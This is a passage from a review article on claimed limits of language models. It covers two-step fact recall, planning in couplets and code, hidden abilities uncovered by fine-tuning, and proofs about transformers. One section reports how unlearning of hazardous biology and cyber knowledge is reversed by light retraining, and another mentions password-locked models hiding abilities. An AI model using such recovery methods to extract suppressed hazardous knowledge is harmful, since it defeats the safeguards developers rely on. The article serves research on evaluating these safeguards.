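Lin and colleagues call this solution a shortcut. They found that larger transformers behaved similarly, and that correct two-step answers from fine-tuned mainstream models also coincided with a direct association. They also cite Liu and others (2026), who could sometimes decode the answer in an earlier layer than the bridge entity. A model that always looked up one fact after the other should not show this order, so Biran and colleagues' account can't explain every correct answer.

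### Facts that only the lower layers can use

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Boshi Wang and three co-authors trained a small transformer on an artificial version of the task. Long after the model had memorised its training examples, it began to answer new two-step questions correctly, a delayed change researchers call grokking. According to Balesni and colleagues, the ability didn't extend to examples unlike those in training.

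In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of data to find out why. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 artificial facts. Of these, 95% could also appear in two-step training questions, while the other 5% were only shown in isolation. The table shows how well this model and a modified version with a loop combined facts in new two-step questions.

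| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model failed when it had seen the second fact only in isolation. It identified the bridge entity by layer 5, so the problem lay in the second lookup. Zhang and colleagues found that when the model recalled a single fact, it also had the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only converted it into an output. A simple linear formula reproduced this conversion almost perfectly. Training on an isolated fact therefore never required the upper layers to look anything up, as they had to in a two-step question.

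Biran and colleagues had suspected that later layers lack the knowledge for the second step, and this result suggests how training could cause that. It may also explain why putting the facts in order didn't help Llama 3 8B. The upper layers learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contained "Hay", but in the test they had to start from a result computed inside the model.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. They first trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, using internal activations instead of words as inputs. This substantially improved the ordinary transformer's results, even though the extra training contained no two-step questions.

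The other remedy was to loop the model by giving its top four layers the same weights as its bottom four, so that each forward pass applies the same block of layers twice. The second application can use any fact that the first can, so the loop acts as permanent back-patching, with no need to choose the layers. On sentences based on Wikidata, the looped models scored between 74% and 79% when only the second fact was isolated, and between 62% and 66% when both facts were.

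The claim that ordinary training on separate facts doesn't teach transformers to combine them no longer holds for small models in simple settings. Lin and colleagues overcame this limit by adding training examples that contain no two-step questions, though the resulting models relied on direct associations. The claim is still unsettled for large models that learn both facts through fine-tuning, because the clearest successes come from small models trained from scratch.

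Biran and colleagues also suggested a limit for the whole architecture. If it means that no transformer can reliably combine two facts in one pass, it also no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary eight-layer model did so perfectly for facts it was trained to combine, and its failures on other facts came from how it had learned them. An ordinary transformer may still need to store many facts twice, once for each step, and published tests have not settled whether large models can learn to store most of their facts this way. In practice, models avoid the problem by writing down the bridge entity.

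## Planning ahead: little sign in small models, evidence in larger ones

Language models learn to predict one token at a time, but they could still choose a word before they reach it. A model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet could choose the rhyme first and build the line towards it, or add one plausible word after another and look for a rhyme only at the end. Both methods can produce the same line, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model.

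### What counts as planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning inside a model's activations. The first, forward planning, requires an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to shape the words in between so that they lead up to the later one. Researchers can test both conditions by altering the representation. If it is a plan, both the later word and the words before it should change.

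Being able to predict a later word from a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model is planning. If a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but the task requires no planning. Showing that the representation causes the later word isn't enough either, because in planning it also influences the words in between. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin and use this representation two tokens later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital is called, so the representation of Austin probably has no influence on it.

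### Later words in a single hidden state

A hidden state is a model's activations at one position after one layer. When GPT-J reads "Madison Square Garden is located in", it uses the state at "in" to predict the next token, "New". *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a state also contains the tokens that follow, such as "York" and "City".

"Future Lens" copied a single hidden state from GPT-J into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model continued with the original text. The most successful version used a prompt of ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens. At some layers it recovered GPT-J's later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that predicts each token from the previous one.

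The test was fairly generous. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they supplied the tokens in between, so the prompt already contained "New" when the model had to produce "York". Accuracy rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

Pal and colleagues did not claim a limit on planning. Their result shows that a state can contain information about later tokens, but it doesn't show why. The state at "in" may represent the whole name of the city simply because that helps predict "New".

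### Training a model to ignore later words

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this kind of useful by-product "breadcrumbs". The alternative is "pre-caching", in which a model computes something to help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the current one.

Ordinary training encourages pre-caching. Later positions can attend to earlier ones, so an error at the tenth token also adjusts the calculations at the third. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, the training signal is

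∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for all j ≥ i

Wu and colleagues removed every term in which j is greater than i. Under this "myopic" training, each position learns only to predict its own next token, though later positions can still use what it computes. The difference in performance between an ordinary model and a myopic one therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

The first test used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. When the switch is off, the model must output x. When it is on, the model must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A small two-layer transformer can compute this sum much more easily if each position computes its own sine in advance. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes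 confirmed that the ordinary model computed the sines in advance. The architecture can therefore prepare for later outputs when a task demands it.

On ordinary text the difference was small. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design from scratch on 4.6 million short passages:

| Model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
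| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's error by 2.05. The myopic model, which had no incentive to prepare for later tokens, achieved 94% of that improvement. In another test, a model that attended to an ordinary model's earlier states, but had only its own next token to predict, reached an error of 3.26. This was only slightly below the ordinary model's error, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the current token to help predict later ones.

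Wu and colleagues concluded only that small language models "do not intentionally prepare information for the future to a significant extent". When they repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models, and they suggested that these were planning "in a way that small models cannot". The Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training before the experiment, so their results are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2.

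Pre-caching also differs from planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, because storing a sine for later doesn't involve representing a later output. Representing the upcoming noun "accountant" immediately helps a model choose between "a" and "an", so even myopic training could teach it to represent the noun before the article. A small benefit from pre-caching therefore doesn't rule out planning over short distances.

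*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader doubt about planning, Kambhampati's argument that a system which takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". The paper notes that this argument would also apply to planning inside the activations. The argument is based on the amount of computation per token rather than on findings about a model's internals, so it is not a limit claim in the sense used here.

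### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" by the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation.

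When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. Both the last word and the words before it changed, which meets both conditions for planning. The graph for the word "like" suggested a mechanism in which the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which promote phrases such as "like a". Altering the planning features affected the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break.

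They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For example, when they inserted the "green" feature after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with the first line.

Maar and colleagues object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce. The random sample partly addresses the concern that the examples were hand-picked, but the 70% measures how often the model follows a plan the researchers gave it, not how often it forms one by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, either the model didn't plan or their method missed the features.

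The couplet is still enough to refute the statement that language models never plan, but it leaves open whether other models do.

### The same couplet in a smaller model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that represented a later word and that, when suppressed, removed that word and changed both the next word and the words in between. They found none. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so it appears to have improvised.

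The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the index 1 near the end of the command. Features for "1" were already active when the model wrote a comma eight tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote the "1", and failed the task.

Nainani and colleagues identified 13 cases of planning and 11 of improvisation among 60 programming tasks that the model solved. They could not classify the other 36, for example because the later word already appeared in the prompt or because suppression made the output nonsensical. With so many tasks unclassified, the results are better evidence that a small model can plan than of how often it does.

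Gemma-2-2B had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The base version, without this training, solved all 11 tasks in which the tuned model improvised but only 7 of the 13 in which the tuned model planned. In one failure, the base model represented two competing continuations of a formula, and suppressing the wrong one made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves existing planning rather than creating it.

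### "A" or "an" before the noun

Hanna and Ameisen tested the effect of size more directly with five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with the right article. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model recognised more than 80% of the cases that need "an".

In that model, features for "accountant" activated others that promote "an". Switching off the features for planned nouns made models less likely to choose "an" when it was correct. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose the wrong article, multiplying these features' activity by five often pushed them towards the right one. These two models therefore had part of the mechanism but did not activate it strongly enough to succeed reliably.

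Another task makes it less likely that the model treats "an accountant" as a single familiar unit. After a sentence about how many dogs had left, the model had to write "is" or "are" before the number that remained. Models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but failed to use it to choose the verb, and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

Couplets gave a weaker result. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers altered the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words it wrote before the rhyme were no better suited to the new rhyme than the original words. The model mostly began its line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line break made it attend to the previous line and retrieve the sound. In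 some exceptions, it prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, so the contrast between the two models doesn't simply reflect different teams' standards. Hanna and Ameisen write that "even large models seldom plan far ahead", where "large" means up to 14 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning backwards. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, the text still supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict "accountant", so the mistake doesn't affect the later prediction. In reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, mistakes would carry forward, which might encourage more planning. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this.

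### A plan or a look back at the previous line

Maar and colleagues were much more positive, describing planning as "a universal mechanism" found in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models. For each of 20 pairs of rhyme sounds, they calculated the average difference between a model's activations on lines ending in one sound and lines ending in the other. Adding this difference at the end of a line usually made the model rhyme with the new sound about as often as it normally rhymed with the original one.

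This worked at the last word of the first line in every model, but only a few models responded strongly when the researchers made the change at the line break. The position matters because a model that doesn't plan could also respond to a change at the last word. If the change makes the activations for "sick" resemble those for "pain", a model that uses them only when it reaches the end of the second line will still rhyme with "pain".

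Maar and colleagues therefore also examined the words in between. They took the second lines each model had written, deleted the last word and the first line, and had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the wording itself must have favoured that rhyme. Lines written under the altered activations favoured the new rhyme about as much as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

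The contrast with the Qwen couplets may come from how the models were tested. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which could have hidden a modest benefit of better preparation. The preparation that Maar and colleagues detected may also cover only a few words. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line mostly affect predictions near the end of that line.

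In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested which models use information stored at the line break. Probes could read the coming rhyme there in the largest model of each of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines used the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, although replacing the activations at the last word before the break worked in all three models. Qwen and Llama therefore still relied on that word, even though the rhyme was also available at the line break.

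The 63% is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. Still, the difference between the models is clear, and it shows that size isn't the only factor, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

The task also affects how far ahead a model prepares. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did, whereas rhymes could be read at about that distance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that information about later tokens faded quickly in one artificial task but remained high in another that rewards working backwards.

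### Look-ahead in a chess network

There is also evidence of planning outside language models, in chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that proposes moves for the program Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They selected puzzles that the network solved and that are hard to solve without considering future moves. Patching the activations at a single square had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move when a piece would move to that square later in the solution. The network therefore used information about future moves to choose its current one.

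The choice of puzzles favoured look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network relies on it. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and could not describe the full algorithm. They warned that their findings allow no immediate conclusions about language models. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that the same network could process information up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative sequences, but that this depended heavily on the position.

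*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned expectations about good moves can override its look-ahead. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network can't look ahead. Similarly, one couplet written without planning is weak evidence that a language model can't plan.

### How the claim has fared

The claim that language models do little to prepare for later words still stands for models of GPT-2's size. No later study has repeated the myopic training, and the failures of the smallest Qwen models are consistent with the claim. It no longer holds for language models in general, since Claude 3.5 Haiku meets both conditions for planning in at least some couplets, and Gemma-2-2B does in some programs. This is a borderline example of a limit inferred from internals because the main evidence on ordinary text came from comparing the errors of differently trained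 models, not from examining their activations. Wu and colleagues had also reported the trend with model size, so the later results extend their findings more than they contradict them.

It is still unclear whether models can plan a paragraph or an argument without writing anything down. The language tests cover only the planning of a rhyme, a grammatical article, a verb or a few tokens of code, and none included the leading models of 2026.

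## Absent or unused: abilities that fine-tuning brings back

Nainani and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning had improved Gemma-2-2B's existing planning rather than created it. Whenever a model fails a test, the same question arises of whether it lacks the ability or has it but doesn't use it.

An ability is absent if the model's weights don't contain what the task requires, so only further training can supply it. It is unused if the weights contain what the task requires but ordinary prompts don't activate it. If an ability is unused, any claim that the model would fail even after elicitation is wrong.

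### How much training it takes

To test whether an ability is absent or merely unused, researchers usually fine-tune the model and measure how quickly the ability appears. They then give the same training to a control model that never had the ability. If the first model succeeds after 30 steps and the control needs 3,000, the first model's original weights must have made the ability easier to learn.

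The choice of test questions also matters. Suppose the invented model that can name the weekday up to 30 days ahead is fine-tuned on 20 examples from 31 to 50 days ahead, and then answers correctly for every number up to 100. The examples didn't include the answers for 51 to 100 days, so the model probably had some unused way of dividing by seven. If researchers had trained and tested it on the same numbers, it might only have memorised a longer table.

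It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning taught an ability or elicited it when the model already had the parts but had never combined them. A model that can divide and knows the order of the weekdays may need only a few examples to learn to work out the day of the week. Fast learning then shows that the parts were present, but the fine-tuning may still have taught the model to combine them. Training can also create new mechanisms, as it did for long multiplication. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers operational definitions of teaching and elicitation, meant to make studies of the difference more precise.

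Researchers can check the test on abilities they have hidden themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore such abilities fully, but warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations.

### A thin change over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning deletes abilities or only covers them. They defined an ability in terms of a model's activations. A model M has the ability to compute f on a given set of inputs if, for every input x in that set, there is some layer ℓ where

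Read_ℓ(M(x)) = f(x)

Here Read_ℓ is a linear readout from layer ℓ. By this definition, a model can have an ability that its output doesn't show. Whether it has the ability also depends on the set of inputs. A circuit built to add 8-bit numbers can add, even though it gives wrong answers for longer ones.

In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one.

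Several models appeared to keep their ability to count "a"s even after fine-tuning stopped them from using it. Linear probes could still read the count from their activations, and removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability. Jain and colleagues used the term "wrapper" for the small component that fine-tuning added. At a higher learning rate, fine-tuning sometimes reduced the probes' accuracy, so it can do more than add a wrapper.

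They then tested small language models trained on simple stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control model had never seen stories with twists. The table shows what share of the stories written by the control and one of the fine-tuned models had a twist.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
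| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models started at the same level, so their outputs alone would not have shown the difference. The fine-tuned model improved much faster at first, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. These percentages are all multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only a few stories. But prediction error also supports the result, because the fine-tuned models' error fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

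Anyone who concluded from the missing twists that fine-tuning had deleted that model's ability would have been wrong. The case is borderline because Jain and colleagues created the apparent deletion themselves to test that inference. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities, but their evidence comes from small models and simple tasks.

### The same circuit, used better

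Fine-tuning can also strengthen an ability that a model already uses. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. A typical prompt describes the contents of seven boxes in phrases such as "The apple is in box F", and ends with "Box F contains the".

In Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the whole model's accuracy. Some of these heads find the position of the right object in the text, others pass this position on, and a final group fetches the object. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

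| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. In the two models trained on arithmetic, the original circuit accounted for 88% to 89% of the full model's accuracy. After fine-tuning adjusted the weights, these 72 heads alone did better than the entire original Llama-7B. A circuit's accuracy in one model is therefore not an upper limit on what the same components can do.

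To locate the improvement, the researchers copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Replacing the output of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

Fine-tuning also added heads to the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models directly, they found 175 heads, including most of the original ones. The added heads did the same jobs as the originals. Nobody had claimed that Llama-7B could not track objects, so this case has no outcome label. It also covers only one task, and the researchers wrote that it would take more tasks and models to show whether the pattern is typical.

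### Facts that models recognise but don't state

Some information is so rarely used that a model almost never expresses it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs)

The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from its activations. To score answers from activations, the researchers trained a linear probe on other questions to tell whether a proposed answer was right. If the probe gives a higher K than any score based on output probabilities, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

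One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, and in 1,000 attempts it never answered "Volvo Buses". Its output probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. The best output-based score was the probability that the model would answer "True" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. Llama did relatively well on this score, which explains part of the difference between the two models.

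For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of a model's answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates. In 9% of the questions, the probe scored it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. The share fell to 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Some of these successes could be luck. If a model had produced ten different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in eleven. Luck is less likely to explain the overall gap in K, which was statistically significant for every model and type of question.

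The hidden knowledge was only partly useful in practice. On average, the models' most direct answer was right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 answers raised accuracy to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Inferring from a model's 1,000 wrong answers that it has no information about a fact would therefore be wrong in some cases. Gekhman and colleagues inferred a different limit from their results, "a fundamental limitation in the generation process of LLMs". They used only one wording for each question and no models above 9 billion parameters, so whether the limitation is fundamental is undecided. Other prompts, further training or larger models might still produce the missing answers.

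### Claims that knowledge had been removed

Developers sometimes use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a particular subject while leaving the rest intact. If it works, even someone who gets past the model's refusals should find no dangerous knowledge to extract.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They also introduced an unlearning method called CUT, which minimises

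L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a "novice". L_retain penalises changes to the model's activations on ordinary text, and α sets the balance between the two.

After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr answered 29.3% of the biology questions correctly, down from 65.5%. Random guessing would score 25%. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, though it lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

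Li and colleagues tested whether the model still held knowledge that its answers didn't reveal. They trained linear probes at every layer on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, so they inferred that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially" but prevents the model from recalling it. They also reported that an automated attack had failed on one prompt about biology and one about cybersecurity.

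Later studies tested RMU, a method that also disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text and that they credit to the same paper. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared RMU with NPO, another unlearning method, and with DPO, which they used to train the model, Zephyr, to refuse. Before any of this training, Zephyr scored 64.4% on the biology questions. The internal readout in the table converts the activations at each layer directly into scores for the four answers.

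| Method | Accuracy after training | Best internal readout | Accuracy after light retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The model treated with RMU regained 94% of the accuracy it had lost, making RMU the easiest method to reverse. The internal readout would have led researchers to expect the opposite, because by that measure RMU appeared to have removed the most knowledge.

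Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge by retraining the model on material unrelated to the questions. In another test they left the weights unchanged, and the RMU model reached 64.7%. The knowledge must therefore have been in the weights all along, not just taught again by light retraining. They note that the original work on RMU had also found that fine-tuning could undo the protection.

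In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to rule out reteaching. They split a set of independent facts into two groups, applied unlearning to both, retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. Knowing the date of one historical event doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated one, so any improvement on the second group must come from information that was still in the model.

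Their standard for removal uses mutual information. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, the answer is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, the weights after unlearning would have to be equally likely whichever answer had been true.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B. For facts the model learned in pretraining, the three unlearning methods left at least 88% of the original accuracy recoverable. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, guessing among four options would score 25% on average, which would already count as recovering 38% of the original accuracy.

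To check whether the training was just reteaching the facts, the researchers gave the same training to a model that had never seen the set of invented birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays left out of the training, which is close to guessing. They also built a model in which they knew the birthdays were present but hidden. Its accuracy had fallen from 98% to 35%, and the same training brought it back to 83%.

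Two of the three methods were much harder to reverse on facts that a model had learned through fine-tuning, with less than 35% of the accuracy recoverable. Tests that first teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is. Even when recovery fails, the information may still be in the model. Deeb and Roger point out that their test could miss facts that are each hidden in a different place.

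The claim that the knowledge had been removed was wrong about the same model. Probes read a model's activations, but the knowledge is stored in its weights. RMU disturbs the activations on exactly the questions that the probes use, so the probes can fail while the stored knowledge remains largely intact. Jain and colleagues' definition of an ability has the same weakness, because it depends on a linear readout from the activations. By that definition, the RMU model would have lost knowledge that Łucki and colleagues could restore without changing any weights.

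*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) concludes that supposedly removed abilities can return, particularly when they were removed by fine-tuning or simple changes to the weights, and that the field still needs standard benchmarks.

### Leaving the data out of pretraining

A model that was never trained on the relevant text should behave like the control in these tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A second version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones.

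The filtered models did poorly on questions about the excluded subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text on that subject, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so the result shows that the knowledge is slow to restore, not that the models can't learn it.

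*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with RMU in models of different sizes. Once retraining began, the RMU models' prediction error on the suppressed subject fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models' error fell gradually. We would expect this difference if RMU leaves knowledge in the model but unused, and filtering keeps the model from learning it.

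At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the relevant documents needed 1.5 times as much retraining data as the RMU model to reach the performance of an unfiltered model. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents increased the ratio to 13. The gap between filtering and RMU grew with model size, although larger models of both kinds needed less retraining relative to their original training.

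*DETER* (2026) uses filtering as its main baseline and examines whether developers could use the data that filtering discards to make a model harder to retrain. It measures success by how much fine-tuning the model needs to match an unfiltered one, which is again the test for absent abilities.

The claim that filtered models lack the excluded knowledge has held up under the amounts of retraining that researchers have tried. It is a borderline case of a limit inferred from a model's internals, because the evidence comes from the models' training data and how slowly they relearn, not from their activations. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use the missing information without any retraining when a prompt or a search tool supplied it.

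## Limits that have held so far

The claim about filtered models has survived its tests, but in many of the earlier cases a model did what researchers had inferred it could not. Some other limits have held, at least in part, including limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, on how well it learns to search, and on recalling a fact in the opposite order from the one it learned. Limits that hold get less attention, because one success is enough to refute a claimed limit and makes a publishable result, while another failed attempt to break it draws little notice. Someone who read only about the refuted claims might therefore expect every limit to disappear with the next model.

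### What one forward pass can compute

The best-established limits have been proved mathematically for every transformer of a given design. They receive no outcome label because they don't come from examining trained models, but the proofs show what it takes to support a claim about a whole architecture.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, considered two simple tasks. One is parity, where the model must tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The other is to tell whether the brackets in a string match up. Hahn first assumed "hard" attention, in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. He proved that for any such transformer, fixing a small share of the input, say 10%, can draw the heads' attention so that the output depends on at most c of the other symbols, where c doesn't grow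 with the length of the string. In parity, a long enough string therefore contains a symbol that has no effect on the model's output, even though flipping it changes the right answer.

Language models in use have soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. For these models, Hahn proved only that changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by n. The model's confidence in the right answer therefore approaches chance as strings get longer, but it could still be right by a tiny margin. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) constructed a transformer that computes parity exactly, and showed that its confidence need not fall with length if it uses layer normalization, a standard step that rescales activations.

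The result about brackets has a similar exception. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proved that even a hard-attention network can check brackets nested up to D deep if it has D + 1 layers. Hahn's proofs are still valid, but they don't show that practical transformers fail at either task. He noted that for any maximum length, there is a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length.

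In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a bound that also covers soft attention. They compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Some of these gates check whether at least k of their inputs are 1, so they can count. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve if their depth stays fixed as the input grows and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

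Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass, whatever its weights. They mainly assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to record a position in the text. The bound follows from the parallel processing of positions that makes transformers efficient to train, because a longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers.

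Suppose a model reads a list of moves, each of which rearranges five cups, and has to say where every cup ends up. Following the list takes one step per move. Researchers widely conjecture that this problem is not in TC⁰, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains, but nobody has proved it.

Many of the bound's consequences depend on conjectures of this kind. According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, it is still unknown whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as a power of the input's length. Most theorists believe that P is larger. If the two were equal, the bound would not rule out solving systems of linear equations, one of Merrill and Sabharwal's main examples. Some newer limits need no conjecture, and *When Chain-of-Thought Helps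 and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and others (2024) with the first such limits for multi-layer transformers that generate text.

### How written steps lift the bound

Merrill and Sabharwal's bound doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. A model tracking the cups can write down the arrangement after each move. The next pass then only has to apply one move to the latest arrangement, which a few layers can do. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps on an input of length n.

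| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not whether one-way links connect two points in a network |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed set of states can, including the positions of the cups |
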